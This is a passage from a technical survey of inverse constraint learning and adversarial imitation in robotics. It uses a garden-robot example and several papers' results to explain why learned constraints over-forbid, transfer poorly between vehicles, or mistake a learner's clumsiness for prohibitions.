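They trained an expert for each version with full knowledge of the obstacle, then ran the multi-task method of Kim and colleagues on the demonstrations. The first version of their paper used about 150 start-and-goal tasks and the final one about 200, with three random seeds. The network's output could range only from −1 to 1, so they counted a state as forbidden when it scored above 0.6. For comparison, they computed the true tubes with a numerical solver on a grid with 200 steps in each of the three dimensions.

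For the agile car, the tube and the learned constraint were both close to the obstacle. For the sluggish car, both were noticeably larger. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to parts of the space that the demonstrations covered thinly. Thin coverage could also have enlarged the forbidden region around the obstacle, since a driver who stays far from it leaves safe states unvisited. Still, the learned constraint grew with the true tube when the car became less agile, as the theorem predicts. The experiment covers one obstacle and one simple kind of vehicle.

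It also suggests that the distinction had gone unnoticed because much earlier work used agile systems, for which the tube and the failure set nearly coincide. In a maze where the learner moves one cell at a time and can always turn back, the two are identical.

### Moving a constraint to another body

Suppose an engineer learns the constraint from the car with good brakes and applies it to the car with weak ones. At 10 m/s and 15 metres from the tree, the weaker car is already bound to crash, but the constraint doesn't flag its state. Even if it brakes as hard as it can, it is still moving at about 7 m/s when it enters the flagged region, five metres from the tree. Qadri and colleagues warn that a robot exploring under such a constraint is likely to end up in the failure set.

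The harm depends on how the car uses the constraint. A controller that checks only the next moment will crash, but a policy trained to look ahead in a simulator, where crashes do no harm, can learn to brake at 20 metres because braking later always leads into the flagged region. By the logic of Lemma 4.1, a perfect solver loses nothing by using the borrowed tube, because the states from which the weaker car must eventually enter it are exactly the weaker car's own tube. The transfer is therefore harmless in principle once training is complete, though it can be dangerous during training on a real vehicle.

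In the other direction, the constraint is over-cautious. The better car inherits a rule that it must start braking 20 metres from the tree when driving at 10 m/s. It takes four seconds to cover that distance, but could take three if it braked later. This hardly matters on an open road, but with obstacles on both sides, two oversized regions could overlap and close a gap that the better car could have driven through.

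This comparison assumes that one vehicle can do everything the other can. If one brakes better and the other turns better, neither tube necessarily contains the other, and a transferred constraint may be too loose in some places and too strict in others.

*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that an absolute constraint learned in one environment will keep a policy in another out of the region that must be forbidden in both. The guarantee doesn't cover states from which failure is unavoidable only in the new environment. A separate guarantee of near-optimal reward weakens as the dynamics of the two environments diverge. In the paper's grid-world tests, learned constraints remained safe and allowed near-expert reward when the reward function changed and the chance of a random move rose from 5% to 10%,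 which is a much milder change in dynamics than fitting a car with weaker brakes.

### When the larger set is the useful one

If the body stays the same, forbidding the tube does no harm, because it rules out no policy that could have succeeded. Qadri and colleagues argue that a learner that knows the tube has fewer policies to search and should need less data, though they did not measure this.

Safety controllers need the larger set. A control barrier function B assigns a number to every state, positive on the safe side and negative on the unsafe side. The controller alters the robot's planned action as little as possible while requiring that

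rate of change of B + α(B) ≥ 0,

where α is an increasing function that is zero at zero. As B approaches zero, the condition allows it to fall only more and more slowly. Every state marked safe must therefore offer some action that keeps the robot safe. The failure set alone is the wrong thing to exclude, because a car one metre from the tree at 10 m/s has not yet failed and has no such action.

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, from October 2025, uses ICL to learn a constraint from demonstrations, labels simulated states as safe or unsafe with that constraint, and trains a neural network on these labels to serve as B. The table below compares the resulting controllers with controllers trained on the true labels.

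| System | Collisions, ICL labels | Collisions, true labels | Goal reached, ICL labels | Goal reached, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that can stop at once | 0% | 0% | 80.6% | 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Car at fixed speed | 1.8% | 0.3% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Quadrotor drone | 17.1% | 1.5% | 77.2% | 98.0% |

The learned labels were nearly as good as the true ones for the pendulum and the car, but much worse for the drone. Part of the drone's problem was the coarse search over possible controls used as a shortcut in training. Without it, collisions fell to 9.3%. Two competing methods that also learn from demonstrations collided far more often, at rates of about 66% and 75%. Performance was highly sensitive to the threshold for calling a state unsafe, which ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 across the four systems.

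The robot that can stop at once is a useful check because its tube is only the obstacle. ICL found the obstacle, but it also flagged the region far from it, where there were no demonstrations. It flagged this region because the expert had not visited every safe state, not because of physical limits.

*Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) goes further and makes the discriminator itself a barrier function. The method treats all expert data as safe and all learner data as unsafe, which turns the doubtful inference into a training rule. In trials with small real cars in four obstacle layouts, the paper's version of GAIL had no collisions in 20 runs, compared with ten for ordinary GAIL. But it reached the goal only once, and a car that makes little progress has fewer chances to crash. A version that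 plans ahead reached the goal 13 times, also without a collision. Vishwakarma and colleagues acknowledge that their method may suppress safe behaviour when the demonstrations show only a few of the valid strategies.

### Recovering the failure set

Qadri and colleagues propose collecting demonstrations from several bodies, learning a constraint from each, and forbidding only the states that all the constraints forbid, so that the result works for other bodies. Every body's tube contains the failure set, so the intersection does too. The intersection leaves out any state from which one body is bound to fail but another can still avoid failure. Yue and colleagues point to a parallel in reward learning, where researchers have used several experts with the same reward but sufficiently different dynamics.

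Qadri and colleagues leave this repair to future work, and the two cars show its main limitation. At 10 m/s, the intersection of a 10-metre zone and a 20-metre zone is the 10-metre zone. Adding cars with weaker brakes doesn't shrink it, and reducing it to one metre would take a car that brakes at 50 m/s². Intersection works best when the bodies have different strengths, so that each can avoid failure in situations where the others can't. If even one network misses part of the true constraint, the intersection will lack that part too.

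They also suggest choosing features that don't depend on the body. If the classifier uses only the distance to the tree, and the expert sometimes parks a metre away from it, then both cars are allowed anywhere beyond that metre. The new car must still work out when to brake.

When the dynamics are known, a method can avoid the problem in another way. Stocking and colleagues extended Scobee and Sastry's algorithm, which adds as few prohibitions as possible, to continuous motion. Once such an algorithm has forbidden the water, its model gives every route across the bank a probability of zero, so forbidding the bank too would not improve the fit. In the pendulum test, with suitable settings, the method ranked the true constraint among the five most likely of 100 candidates after nine demonstrations. Chou and colleagues instead keep only the prohibitions common to every possible explanation.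 Their method never forbids the bank, because any quicker route across it also enters the water, and forbidding the water is enough to explain why the owner didn't take that route. They prove that the result lies inside the true constraint, provided that no grid cell mixes safe and unsafe states and the sampled trajectories register every cell they cross.

### Physical limits and learner errors

Training the robot better won't remove the flag on the bank, because that flag reflects the physical limits of the owner's wheelbarrow, and Theorem 4.2 already assumes a perfect learner. The ditch is flagged because the robot steers badly. The wheelbarrow's brakes, however poor, would not make the ditch forbidden.

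If an engineer improves only the robot's steering, the flag on the ditch should fade while the flag on the bank stays. If she records new trips with a wheelbarrow that grips the bank, and the owner uses that freedom, the flag on the bank should shrink. She can also place a simulated wheelbarrow in a flagged state and search for a way to keep it out of the water. If she finds one, the state was not in the tube of that failure, and something else must explain the flag. For this test, she must know at least one real failure in advance, which is often easier than identifying every state that leads to it.

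## The learner's clumsiness mistaken for a prohibition

The false flag on the ditch would never arise if the robot steered well. But the standard loop often trains the robot poorly, and a bad round can spoil later ones.

### A poor policy, a false constraint, a poorer policy

*Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (Peng and Billard, 2024) describes how a poorly trained learner can lead to an overly strict constraint. Because training the learner fully in every round takes a long time, Peng and Billard follow Anwar and colleagues in updating its policy for a limited number of steps before training the classifier. Occasionally a round produces a very poor policy that visits useless states. The classifier then learns a constraint that forbids too much, and the next policy, trained under that constraint, is even worse.

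A flag on only the ditch would do little harm on trips to the shed, since the robot has no reason to enter the ditch. But a neural network is rarely that precise, and may also flag the lawn beside it, where the owner seldom walks. The next policy then has to steer the robot through a narrower gap, which is harder to learn in the same number of steps. The robot swings wide and gets stuck in the compost, so the classifier flags the compost too. The flag on the ditch itself becomes a problem later, when the owner sends the robot to clear leaves out of it.

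If fully training a policy takes an hour, 30 rounds take more than a day, so engineers have good reason to cut the training short. Full training wouldn't entirely solve the problem, though. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that the usual way of adjusting the penalty weight λ is sensitive to its starting value and learning rate, so the policy may not match the expert's even when the learned constraint is correct. A different solver might avoid this, but it is so much slower that training may not finish in a reasonable time.

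The tolerance is also hard to set. Anwar and colleagues used a very small number rather than zero, because their constraint network never outputs exactly zero and a tolerance of zero would rule out every policy. Peng and Billard re-ran an older experiment and found that a tolerance that is too strict can make λ grow without limit.

### Removing one of three nested problems

*Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) attributes part of the poor performance to the loop's three nested optimisation problems. The loop chooses a constraint c, adjusts λ for that constraint, and trains a policy for that λ.

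They prove that the middle problem is unnecessary if the candidate constraints include every positive multiple of each candidate. The policy only ever responds to the product λc, so doubling λ has the same effect as doubling c. The problem then becomes

max over c, min over learner: J(expert, r − c) − J(learner, r − c).

This is inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward from behaviour) with part of the reward already known. The learned c is the same as before up to a constant factor. An engineer can still use it as a constraint in another task, though she must find a new λ there. The simplification gives up the regret bounds of Kim and colleagues, which don't cover a class of candidates without an upper limit.

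Hugessen and colleagues tested the idea on five simulated robots, with five random seeds for each. With a few practical changes, their version earned significantly more reward before the first violation than Anwar and colleagues' method, and it broke the constraint in fewer episodes on most measures. The most useful change was a penalty on any cost that c assigned to the expert's states. They also used separate networks to predict future rewards and future constraint costs, and periodically reset the last layer of the cost network so that it could adapt as the constraint changed. Those two changes helped only when combined, and then only slightly.

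This is fair evidence that the extra level isn't needed, but weaker evidence that removing it improves the result. The two methods used different reinforcement-learning algorithms, and the results varied a lot between seeds. The experiments also measured rewards and violations, which don't show how many false prohibitions each constraint contained. The simplified loop still alternates between a limited number of policy updates and an update of c, so the robot can still be clumsy when c is updated. And since the penalty covers only the expert's states, it doesn't lower the cost of the ditch.

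### Keeping only the runs that beat the expert

The ditch costs time, while the flower bed saves it. Peng and Billard therefore filter the learner's runs by their return, the total reward of a run. The classifier sees a run only if

return of the run ≥ (1 + α) × return of the demonstration from the same starting point,

where α is a small margin, usually 0.05 in their experiments.

Suppose the owner's demonstration is worth 100, so that a run needs at least 105 to pass.

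| The robot's run | Return | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Falls into the ditch | 60 | Dropped |
| Takes the gravel path | 100 | Dropped |
| Crosses the flowers | 120 | Kept |
| Crosses the flowers, then clips the ditch | 110 | Kept |

The filter removes the pure stumble and also the gravel path, which is no faster than the owner's route. In effect, it applies the principle Chou and colleagues used in their search for better trajectories, that a run is evidence of a broken rule only if it outperforms a competent expert.

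The last run shows the filter's weakness. The shortcut gains 20 and the stumble loses 10, so the run passes with 110. The filter accepts or rejects whole runs, but the classifier learns from individual states, so it flags the ditch as well as the flowers. A stumble gets through whenever the rest of the run gains enough to offset it. This is most likely in the early rounds, when the robot is at its clumsiest and the classifier hasn't yet ruled out the high-reward shortcuts.

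The formula also fails when returns are negative. If the demonstration's return is −100, the threshold with α = 0.05 is −105, so runs slightly worse than the expert's pass. Peng and Billard set α to zero in the one task where the reward was the negative distance to a target, which avoids the problem but removes the margin. Adding α times the absolute value of the demonstration's return to that return would keep the threshold above it, whether the return is positive or negative.

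Their experiments don't show how much the filter helps, because they compared the method with and without a memory for old data but never without the filter.

### Treating the learner's data as unlabeled

An ordinary classifier treats everything in the learner's runs as forbidden, although most of each run is usually permitted. Positive-unlabeled learning avoids that assumption by training a classifier on examples known to be good and a mixture of unknown quality. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) explains that treating the whole mixture as bad creates a systematic bias against the good examples in it. Elsewhere in robotics, *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (2025) uses the technique to train a predictor of risky decisions, and researchers have also applied it to the rewards in GAIL-style imitation.

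For Peng and Billard, the demonstrations are the good examples and the learner's filtered runs are the mixture. Their classifier estimates P(demo | s), the probability that an example of state s came from a demonstration. They want P(permitted | s) instead, and get from one to the other in three steps:

1. Every demonstrated state is permitted, so P(demo | s) = P(permitted | s) × P(demo | permitted, s).
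2. Assume that the last factor is the same number f for every permitted state. Then P(demo | s) = f × P(permitted | s).
3. A state is more likely permitted than not when P(permitted | s) is above 0.5, which is the same as P(demo | s) being above 0.5f.

Only the classifier's threshold changes, from 0.5 to 0.5f. One way to estimate f is to take the classifier's highest output on any demonstrated state, but Peng and Billard chose it by hand in their experiments. Their final thresholds were 0.2 in two tasks and 0.3 in the third. With equal amounts of data from each side, a threshold of 0.2 means the classifier flags a state only if the learner goes there at least four times as often as the expert.

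Lowering the threshold keeps small differences between the robot's and the owner's behavior from being treated as prohibitions. Suppose the robot spends 15% of its time on one bend in the lawn and the owner spends 10% of hers there. The classifier's output is 10/(15 + 10), or 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 would forbid the bend, while one of 0.2 would leave it open.

It doesn't fix the ditch. The robot spends 10% of its time there and the owner 0.1%, so the output is 0.1/10.1, or about 0.01, far below any of these thresholds. The argument fails at its second step, which requires the owner's share of the visits to be the same everywhere that is permitted. Her share is 59% on the lawn and 1% in the ditch. To meet the requirement, the expert and the learner must divide their time over permitted ground in the same proportions and differ only where something is forbidden. A learner that has mastered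 the task might come close to this, but a clumsy one violates it by definition, because clumsiness means going to permitted places where the expert doesn't go.

One of their test tasks suits the assumption well. A point robot earns reward for following a circle of radius 10, but two walls confine it to a strip 12 units wide. Between the walls, the learner and the expert follow much the same arcs. In this task and in one with an irregular obstacle, the method recovered the constraint more accurately than Anwar and colleagues' method did and led to fewer violations. In the third task, where a four-legged robot had to stay on one side of a straight wall, the two methods ended with similar results.

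### Judging by distance from the demonstrations

Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, concede that this assumption can be unrealistic, and replace it. Their new method, PUCL, first picks out the learner's states that are very probably forbidden and then trains an ordinary classifier on those alone:

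1. Keep only the learner's runs that beat the demonstration, as before.
2. For each state in those runs, measure the distance to the nearest demonstrated states (in the position tasks, to the single nearest one).
3. Mark the state as forbidden if the distance exceeds a threshold. From each run, also add the one state closest to those already marked, in case the true boundary lies nearer to the demonstrations.
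4. Train the classifier to separate the marked states from the demonstrations.

The robot can now drift slightly off the owner's track without creating a prohibition. But the further it strays from her route, the more likely PUCL is to treat the place as forbidden, so it is more likely to mark a ditch three metres away than one at the lawn's edge. Only the return filter protects against this, and it still lets mixed runs through. PUCL's version of the filter, (1 − δ) × return ≥ the demonstration's return, has the same problem with signs. In a task where a robot arm had to reach a target around obstacles, the return was the negative length of the path and δ was 0.03, so the filter accepted paths up to about 3% longer than the expert's.

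PUCL did well when the unknown constraint was a speed limit on the arm. Over eight runs, the constraint it learned had an average overlap of 0.87 with the true one, compared with 0.77 for the method of Anwar and colleagues. The resulting policy broke the limit on 3.5% of steps, compared with 28.1% for theirs.

The obstacle task is more revealing, because Peng and Billard ran it with two kinds of learner. One was an ordinary reinforcement learner. The other headed straight for the target and used a formula, not a trained policy, to steer around whatever the classifier had flagged.

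| Measure, average of 15 runs | Trained policy | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden region correctly flagged | 94.2% | 99.9% |
| Flagged region that is really forbidden | 47.6% | 42.1% |
| Overlap with the true constraint | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Unsafe steps | 0.47% | 0.15% |
| Training time | 13.4 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

Both learners were very safe, but more than half of what each constraint forbade was actually permitted. If poor training had caused these mistaken prohibitions, replacing the trained policy should have reduced them. They increased slightly instead, which suggests that the ten demonstrations and the distance rule were responsible.

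The distance threshold is a guess about how much is forbidden. With a threshold of zero, PUCL forbids nearly everything the expert never visited. Distances are hard to interpret for a simulated running robot with 18 state variables, so Peng and Billard assumed that about 80% of the states visited by an unconstrained policy were forbidden and set the threshold to match. They acknowledge that performance depends on the threshold and the distance measure.

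### Forgetting a constraint, and remembering a mistake

A constraint network can also lose what it has learned, which Peng and Billard call constraint forgetting. They illustrate it with a rectangular obstacle. In the first round, the learner cuts through the left side of the obstacle, and the classifier marks that side as forbidden. In the second, the learner has moved elsewhere, so the training data contain nothing from the left side, and small errors can make the network treat that side as allowed again. By the third, the learner and the expert follow almost the same path, so the classifier receives the same states with opposite labels.

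They observed this in the method of Anwar and colleagues, which had found most of the obstacle by iteration 18. At iteration 26, the learner's behavior was close to the demonstrations and part of the constraint had disappeared. By iteration 30, the learner was crossing the true boundary again. Algorithms that add one forbidden grid square at a time avoid this problem because they never remove a square.

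Their remedy is a memory buffer. After each round, the method stores the flagged states from the learner's runs that have the lowest probability of being permitted (the lowest half, third or fifth, depending on the task). The classifier trains on these states again in every later round. Without the buffer, accuracy in the obstacle task kept oscillating after two million training steps. The buffer made little difference for the robot with the straight wall. The mixture of past policies that Gaurav and colleagues train against also keeps old behaviour in the comparison, though they adopted it to avoid a harder optimisation over the separate policies. With the mixture, their proof that the loop converges to the expert's behaviour no longer applies.

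The buffer that preserves true constraints also preserves mistakes, and the ditch is just as likely to enter it as the flower bed. The ditch then stays flagged even after the robot has learned to drive well, because hardly any new data contradict the old flag. Without a buffer, the network might at least have forgotten the ditch along with the flower bed. The early mixed runs, which the filter handles worst, can therefore do the most lasting harm. An engineer could reduce the damage by emptying the buffer once the robot drives competently and letting the loop rediscover the flower bed.

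### Imagined improvements in place of the learner's runs

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues removed the clumsy learner altogether. Their method, Counterfactual KKT or CF-KKT, gets its comparison data from a model of the robot's motion:

1. Train a network on the demonstrations to predict the next state from the current state and the controls.
2. Take 24 consecutive steps of a demonstration and create 64 variants by adding random noise to the expert's controls.
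3. Use the network to predict where each variant leads, and where the expert's original controls lead.
4. Add up the predicted reward of each, plus an estimate of how much reward is still to come from its last state.
5. Keep the variants that beat the original, and train the constraint to be high on average along each of them.

A variant that ends in the ditch should earn less than the original, so the method discards it. Without the estimate in the fourth step, a variant could earn more than the original by rushing ahead for 24 steps and ending in a state it can't recover from.

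The KKT in the name stands for the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which hold at the best solution of a constrained problem. When the owner walks along the edge of the flower bed, a step to the left would save time, so her route can be optimal only if a constraint rules out that step. In the middle of the lawn, no small change would improve her route, so no constraint is needed to explain it. CF-KKT trains the constraint to satisfy an approximate version of these conditions at every recorded step.

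The competing methods also learned from fixed recordings, but needed more of them. The main one, ICSDICE, received 50,000 steps of expert behaviour and 200,000 steps from policies that may have broken the constraint. CF-KKT learned its constraint from the expert's steps alone. Zhang and colleagues then trained a policy under each constraint, using all the recordings for both. On five simulated robots, CF-KKT reduced violations by 35% to 97% compared with ICSDICE. For a four-legged robot with a speed limit, violations fell from 87.5 to 2.8 per thousand steps, and reward fell by about 10%. Another competitor had fewer violations than CF-KKT on a two-legged walker, but earned much less reward.

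They also applied each constraint to the 200,000 steps of mixed behaviour to measure how much it allowed. The table compares the full method with a plain classifier that separates the demonstrations from the same imagined variants.

| Robot and hidden constraint | Really permitted | Permitted by plain classifier | Permitted by CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged, speed limit | 77% | 2% | 68% |
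| Four-legged, joint-speed limit | 63% | 15% | 53% |
| Hopper, foot-angle limit | 45% | 9% | 24% |
| Cheetah, wall behind it | 51% | 1% | 36% |
| Two-legged walker, speed limit | 26% | 4% | 20% |

The plain classifier forbids almost everything that doesn't come from the expert, even though its comparison data contain no clumsy runs. This is partly because a term in its training objective pulls the expert's own scores up to the edge of the forbidden range. Without that term, it permitted 45% of the hopper's steps and 21% of the walker's, both close to the truth, but still only 10% for the four-legged robot with the speed limit. Better comparison data are therefore not enough, and the method also needs a way to set the limit of permitted behaviour. CF-KKT comes much closer to the truth, though it also forbids too much on all five robots.

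### Errors in the learned dynamics

The imagined variants are only as good as the network that predicts them, and that network was trained only on the expert's driving. In the garden, it would have learned how wheels behave on a lawn but not in mud, so it might predict that the robot can cross the ditch at full speed. A variant that takes this apparent shortcut would then beat the owner's route, and the constraint would rise over the ditch. The artifact would return, this time because of the network's prediction error.

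Zhang and colleagues checked the selected variants against the true constraints. Between 92% and 100% of them, depending on the robot, entered the forbidden region at some point, so up to 8% of the supposed violations broke no rule. Among the individual states in the selected variants, between 75% and 100% were forbidden. The rest were permitted states in a high-reward variant, and the training pushed their scores up too. The return filter likewise passes a stumble along with a shortcut. For the cheetah, none of the selected variants broke the constraint on the first step, but 83% were in the forbidden region by the last.

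This check tests only whether the imagined states are forbidden. There is some reason to doubt that a real robot could reach them or would earn the predicted reward. For the simulated robots, the noise added to the controls was so large that more than 60% of the altered controls would hit the upper or lower limit, which takes the network far from the smooth driving it learned from. Predicting 48 steps ahead instead of 24 gave more violations on all five robots, as one would expect if prediction errors accumulate. But predicting only 12 steps ahead was also worse than 24, and the differences were mostly small compared with the spread between runs.

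A separate experiment specified that the constraint was a straight wall and used the method to estimate only its position. The true position was −3. The estimate was −2.98 for the cheetah and −2.05 for the four-legged robot, and the second estimate would close off almost a full unit of permitted ground. Zhang and colleagues link the larger error to demonstrations that fit the optimality conditions poorly. The expert may have been suboptimal or the learned dynamics may have been inaccurate, since the conditions depend on both. They list the quality of the learned dynamics away from the demonstrations as a limitation of the method.

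### Discouraging unfamiliar states without forbidding them

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, gave up on recovering a constraint. Their method, SafeQIL, published in February 2026, still trains a discriminator, which estimates the probability φ(s) that a state belongs with the demonstrations. But the output only adjusts the reward, which at each step becomes

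φ(s) × task reward + (1 − φ(s)) × ln φ(s).

On familiar ground, the robot mostly collects the task reward. In the ditch, φ is about 0.01, so the robot loses about 4.6 points for every step there. SafeQIL uses these rewards and penalties to learn Q-values, which estimate the total future reward from taking an action in a given state. It also caps the Q-values in unfamiliar states, using the value of a similar demonstrated state, so that a large reward is less likely to draw the robot there.

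The discriminator still confuses the ditch with the flower bed, but the confusion does less harm. For a robot already in the ditch, climbing out has a higher Q-value than staying because it leads back to the lawn, so the robot learns to correct its mistake. Papadopoulos and Vouros contrast this with the method of Anwar and colleagues, which multiplies the safety estimates of all the steps in a run, so that a single unfamiliar step can make the whole run look unsafe. The drawback of SafeQIL is that it produces a policy for one task and no constraint that can be reused in the next.

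They tested it on four simulated tasks, with 40 human demonstrations for each. The table gives the average reward and, after the slash, the safety cost, where zero means no violations. VICRL is the constraint-learning method that *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* introduced.

| Task | No constraint | SafeQIL | VICRL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 27.5 / 49 | 5.3 / 34 | 21.9 / 63 | 11.4 / 0 |
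| Circle within boundaries | 58.8 / 392 | 27.1 / 29 | 26.3 / 5 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Press buttons with a car | 19.5 / 299 | −3.8 / 70 | −14.1 / 35 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push an object with a car | 1.5 / 245 | −0.6 / 57 | −9.1 / 56 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost in every task, by 30% in the first and by more than 75% in the others. It also earned less reward in three of the four tasks than the human, who never broke a rule.

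ICL assumes that the learner earns more than the expert by breaking the rules. That assumption fails in the pushing task, where the unconstrained learner ignored every rule and still earned only 1.5, against the human's 7.5. PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains the policies in VICRL, earned at most 0.7, and it also earned less than the human in the button task. In such tasks, the learner and the expert differ mostly in skill. A return filter would discard nearly all of the learner's runs, leaving the classifier with hardly anything to learn from.

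When Papadopoulos and Vouros doubled, quadrupled and octupled the number of demonstrated trips in two of the tasks, the results of nearly every method generally got worse. They suspect this happened because the demonstrator's way of handling the same obstacles drifted over several days of recording, so that similar states were paired with conflicting actions. They didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, an inconsistent expert can make a learned constraint less accurate, much as a clumsy learner can.

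## Classifiers that recognise the source of the data

Suppose the robot now drives as well as the owner but still practises mostly in the evening, while she records her trips mostly in the morning. Long shadows, the nuisance feature here, appear in 90% of the robot's records and 10% of hers.

If shadow length doesn't depend on the place within either set of records, the visit frequencies multiply and the best classifier's score splits into two parts:

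score = ln( L(place) / E(place) ) + ln( L(shadow) / E(shadow) ).

Early in training, the flower bed contributes 4.6 and a long shadow contributes ln 9, or 2.2. As the robot improves, the contribution from place shrinks towards zero everywhere, while the shadow's stays at 2.2. A classifier that uses only the place can sort about 65% of the records correctly at the start and 50% once the robot drives like the owner. One that uses only shadows gets 90% right at both stages. The classifier therefore has to rely more on shadows, which are irrelevant, as the learner improves.

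*Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) measured this shift by saving the discriminator every five iterations of a GAIL run and testing each copy on the same data, which ranged from poor behaviour to good. The early discriminators recognised poor behaviour well, but the final one gave it a higher reward than good behaviour. This may be partly due to forgetting, since a late discriminator no longer trains on poor behaviour. ICL methods that keep earlier learners in the comparison have some protection, because those learners' trips across the flowers keep location informative, but the shadows also separate every earlier learner from the owner.

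A nuisance feature also weakens the training signal in imitation. A common reward in GAIL-like methods is ln(1 + e^(−score)), which is high for behaviour that resembles the expert's. If a good move scores −1 and a bad one scores 1, their rewards are 1.31 and 0.31. If a nuisance feature adds 5 to both scores, the rewards drop to 0.018 and 0.002, and the difference between them shrinks by a factor of about 64.

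The classifier trains on the robot's flawless trips as examples of what to avoid, so those trips are wrongly labelled. Some nuisance features also reveal the source of a trip. The wrong labels make the classifier more likely to rely on these features, because nothing else about a flawless trip could explain its label.

### Successful runs labelled as failures

*Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Saharia and colleagues, 2020) measured how much the wrong labels matter. The experiments used BabyAI, a simulated grid world in which the learner receives a written instruction, such as "go to the yellow key", and sees only the 7-by-7 cells in front of it. The discriminator took the instruction and the whole episode as input, and the learner received its reward at the end of the episode.

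Oracle filtering, a diagnostic tool, uses the true task reward to remove successful episodes from the learner's data before the discriminator trains on it. The learner never receives that reward, so any improvement must come from training the discriminator on the filtered data.

For each task, the largest set contained as many demonstrations as behavioural cloning (supervised copying of the expert's actions) needed to exceed 99% success, which ranged from 125,000 to 354,000 depending on the task. The table gives success rates in percent with a sixty-fourth, an eighth and all of those demonstrations.

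| Task and share of demonstrations | Behavioural cloning | Ordinary GAIL | GAIL with oracle filtering | Wrong instructions and finish detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object, 1/64 | 67.3 | 52.3 | 99.5 | 98.9 |
| Go to an object, 1/8 | 90.8 | 86.6 | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| Go to an object, all | 99.9 | 98.7 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| Pick up an object by location, 1/64 | 65.2 | 60.4 | 98.2 | 96.5 |
| Pick up an object by location, 1/8 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 99.5 | 99.2 |
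| Pick up an object by location, all | 100 | 98.2 | 99.5 | 99.3 |
| Put one object next to another, 1/64 | 26.8 | 26.9 | 66.7 | 98.2 |
| Put one object next to another, 1/8 | 77.9 | 80.8 | 93.1 | 99.6 |
| Put one object next to another, all | 99.9 | 94.9 | 97.4 | 99.3 |

Filtering raised success past 99% on two of the three tasks with an eighth of the demonstrations, which the paper describes as an order-of-magnitude gain in sample efficiency. The paper's text reports this gain for every task, but the third never reached 99% with filtering, even with all the demonstrations. Filtering also helped when the only instruction was "go to the red ball", raising success from 78.5% to 99.7% with the smallest set of demonstrations.

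An imitation learner normally has no true reward to filter with, so Żołna and colleagues constructed failures that nobody has to judge. They paired the learner's run for "go to the yellow key" with a different instruction, such as "go to the red ball". The new pair is almost certainly a failure, however well the learner carried out the original instruction. The discriminator then compares these pairs with demonstrations that have their correct instructions.

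This gives the discriminator a new clue to the source of the data. If the room contains no red ball, it can detect the mismatch before the learner moves. The researchers therefore added a second classifier, which learns to tell finished demonstrations from ones cut short, and averaged the two rewards. With both classifiers, the learner exceeded 99% on all three tasks using an eighth of the demonstrations.

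One variation isolates the ordinary comparison of learner with expert, made without instructions, as the cause of the trouble. With the smallest sets, the wrong-instruction method alone reached success rates of 90.3%, 89.5% and 91.4% on the three tasks. Adding back the ordinary comparison lowered these to 64.2%, 85.3% and 59.4%. The gains also depended on letting the learner end an episode by declaring itself done. Without that action, the full method's success with an eighth of the demonstrations fell from above 99% to between 16% and 64%.

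*Noise-Guided Transport for Imitation Learning* (2025) defends the usual practice of treating the learner's behaviour as negative examples, arguing that the learner is worse than the expert for most of its training. This is reasonable early in training, but the BabyAI results show that labelling the learner's successes as negative can keep it from ever becoming good. With the smallest set on the first task, ordinary GAIL succeeded about half the time, and removing its successes from the negative examples raised this to 99.5%.

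ICL can filter without an oracle because Peng and Billard's return filter removes flawless, lawful trips as well as those in which the learner stumbles. Wrong instructions are less useful for ICL. For example, pairing a trip to the shed with the greenhouse errand produces a failed errand, which gives no information about the flower bed.

### Treating the learner's runs as a mixture

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, avoid deciding which runs succeeded. They treat the demonstrations as known successes and the learner's data as an unlabeled mixture, the idea that Peng and Billard later used for constraints. Write R⁺(X) for the classifier's average loss on data X if the right answer is "success", and R⁻(X) for its average loss if the right answer is "failure". Let η be the share of successes in the learner's data. The loss follows in four steps:

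1. With correct labels, the loss would be ηR⁺(successes) + (1 − η)R⁻(failures).
2. The learner's data is a mixture, so R⁻(learner) = ηR⁻(successes) + (1 − η)R⁻(failures).
3. If the demonstrations represent the successes, then (1 − η)R⁻(failures) = R⁻(learner) − ηR⁻(demonstrations).
4. The training loss is therefore ηR⁺(demonstrations) + max(−β, R⁻(learner) − ηR⁻(demonstrations)).

The maximum in the last step guards against memorisation. The estimate in the third step can be negative, although a real average loss can't. This happens when a network classifies every demonstration as a success and every record from the learner as a failure with near certainty, which makes R⁻(learner) close to zero and R⁻(demonstrations) very large. Ordinary GAIL training favours such a network, but the new loss stops improving once the estimate falls below −β, where β is a small allowance for random variation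 between batches.

Without memorisation, the method makes less difference than one might expect. Where the estimate is positive, the best output for a state is η × E/L. With η = 0.5 and a learner that matches the expert, this is 0.5, as in GAIL. For the ditch it is 0.005, so the method still treats clumsiness as failure at the task.

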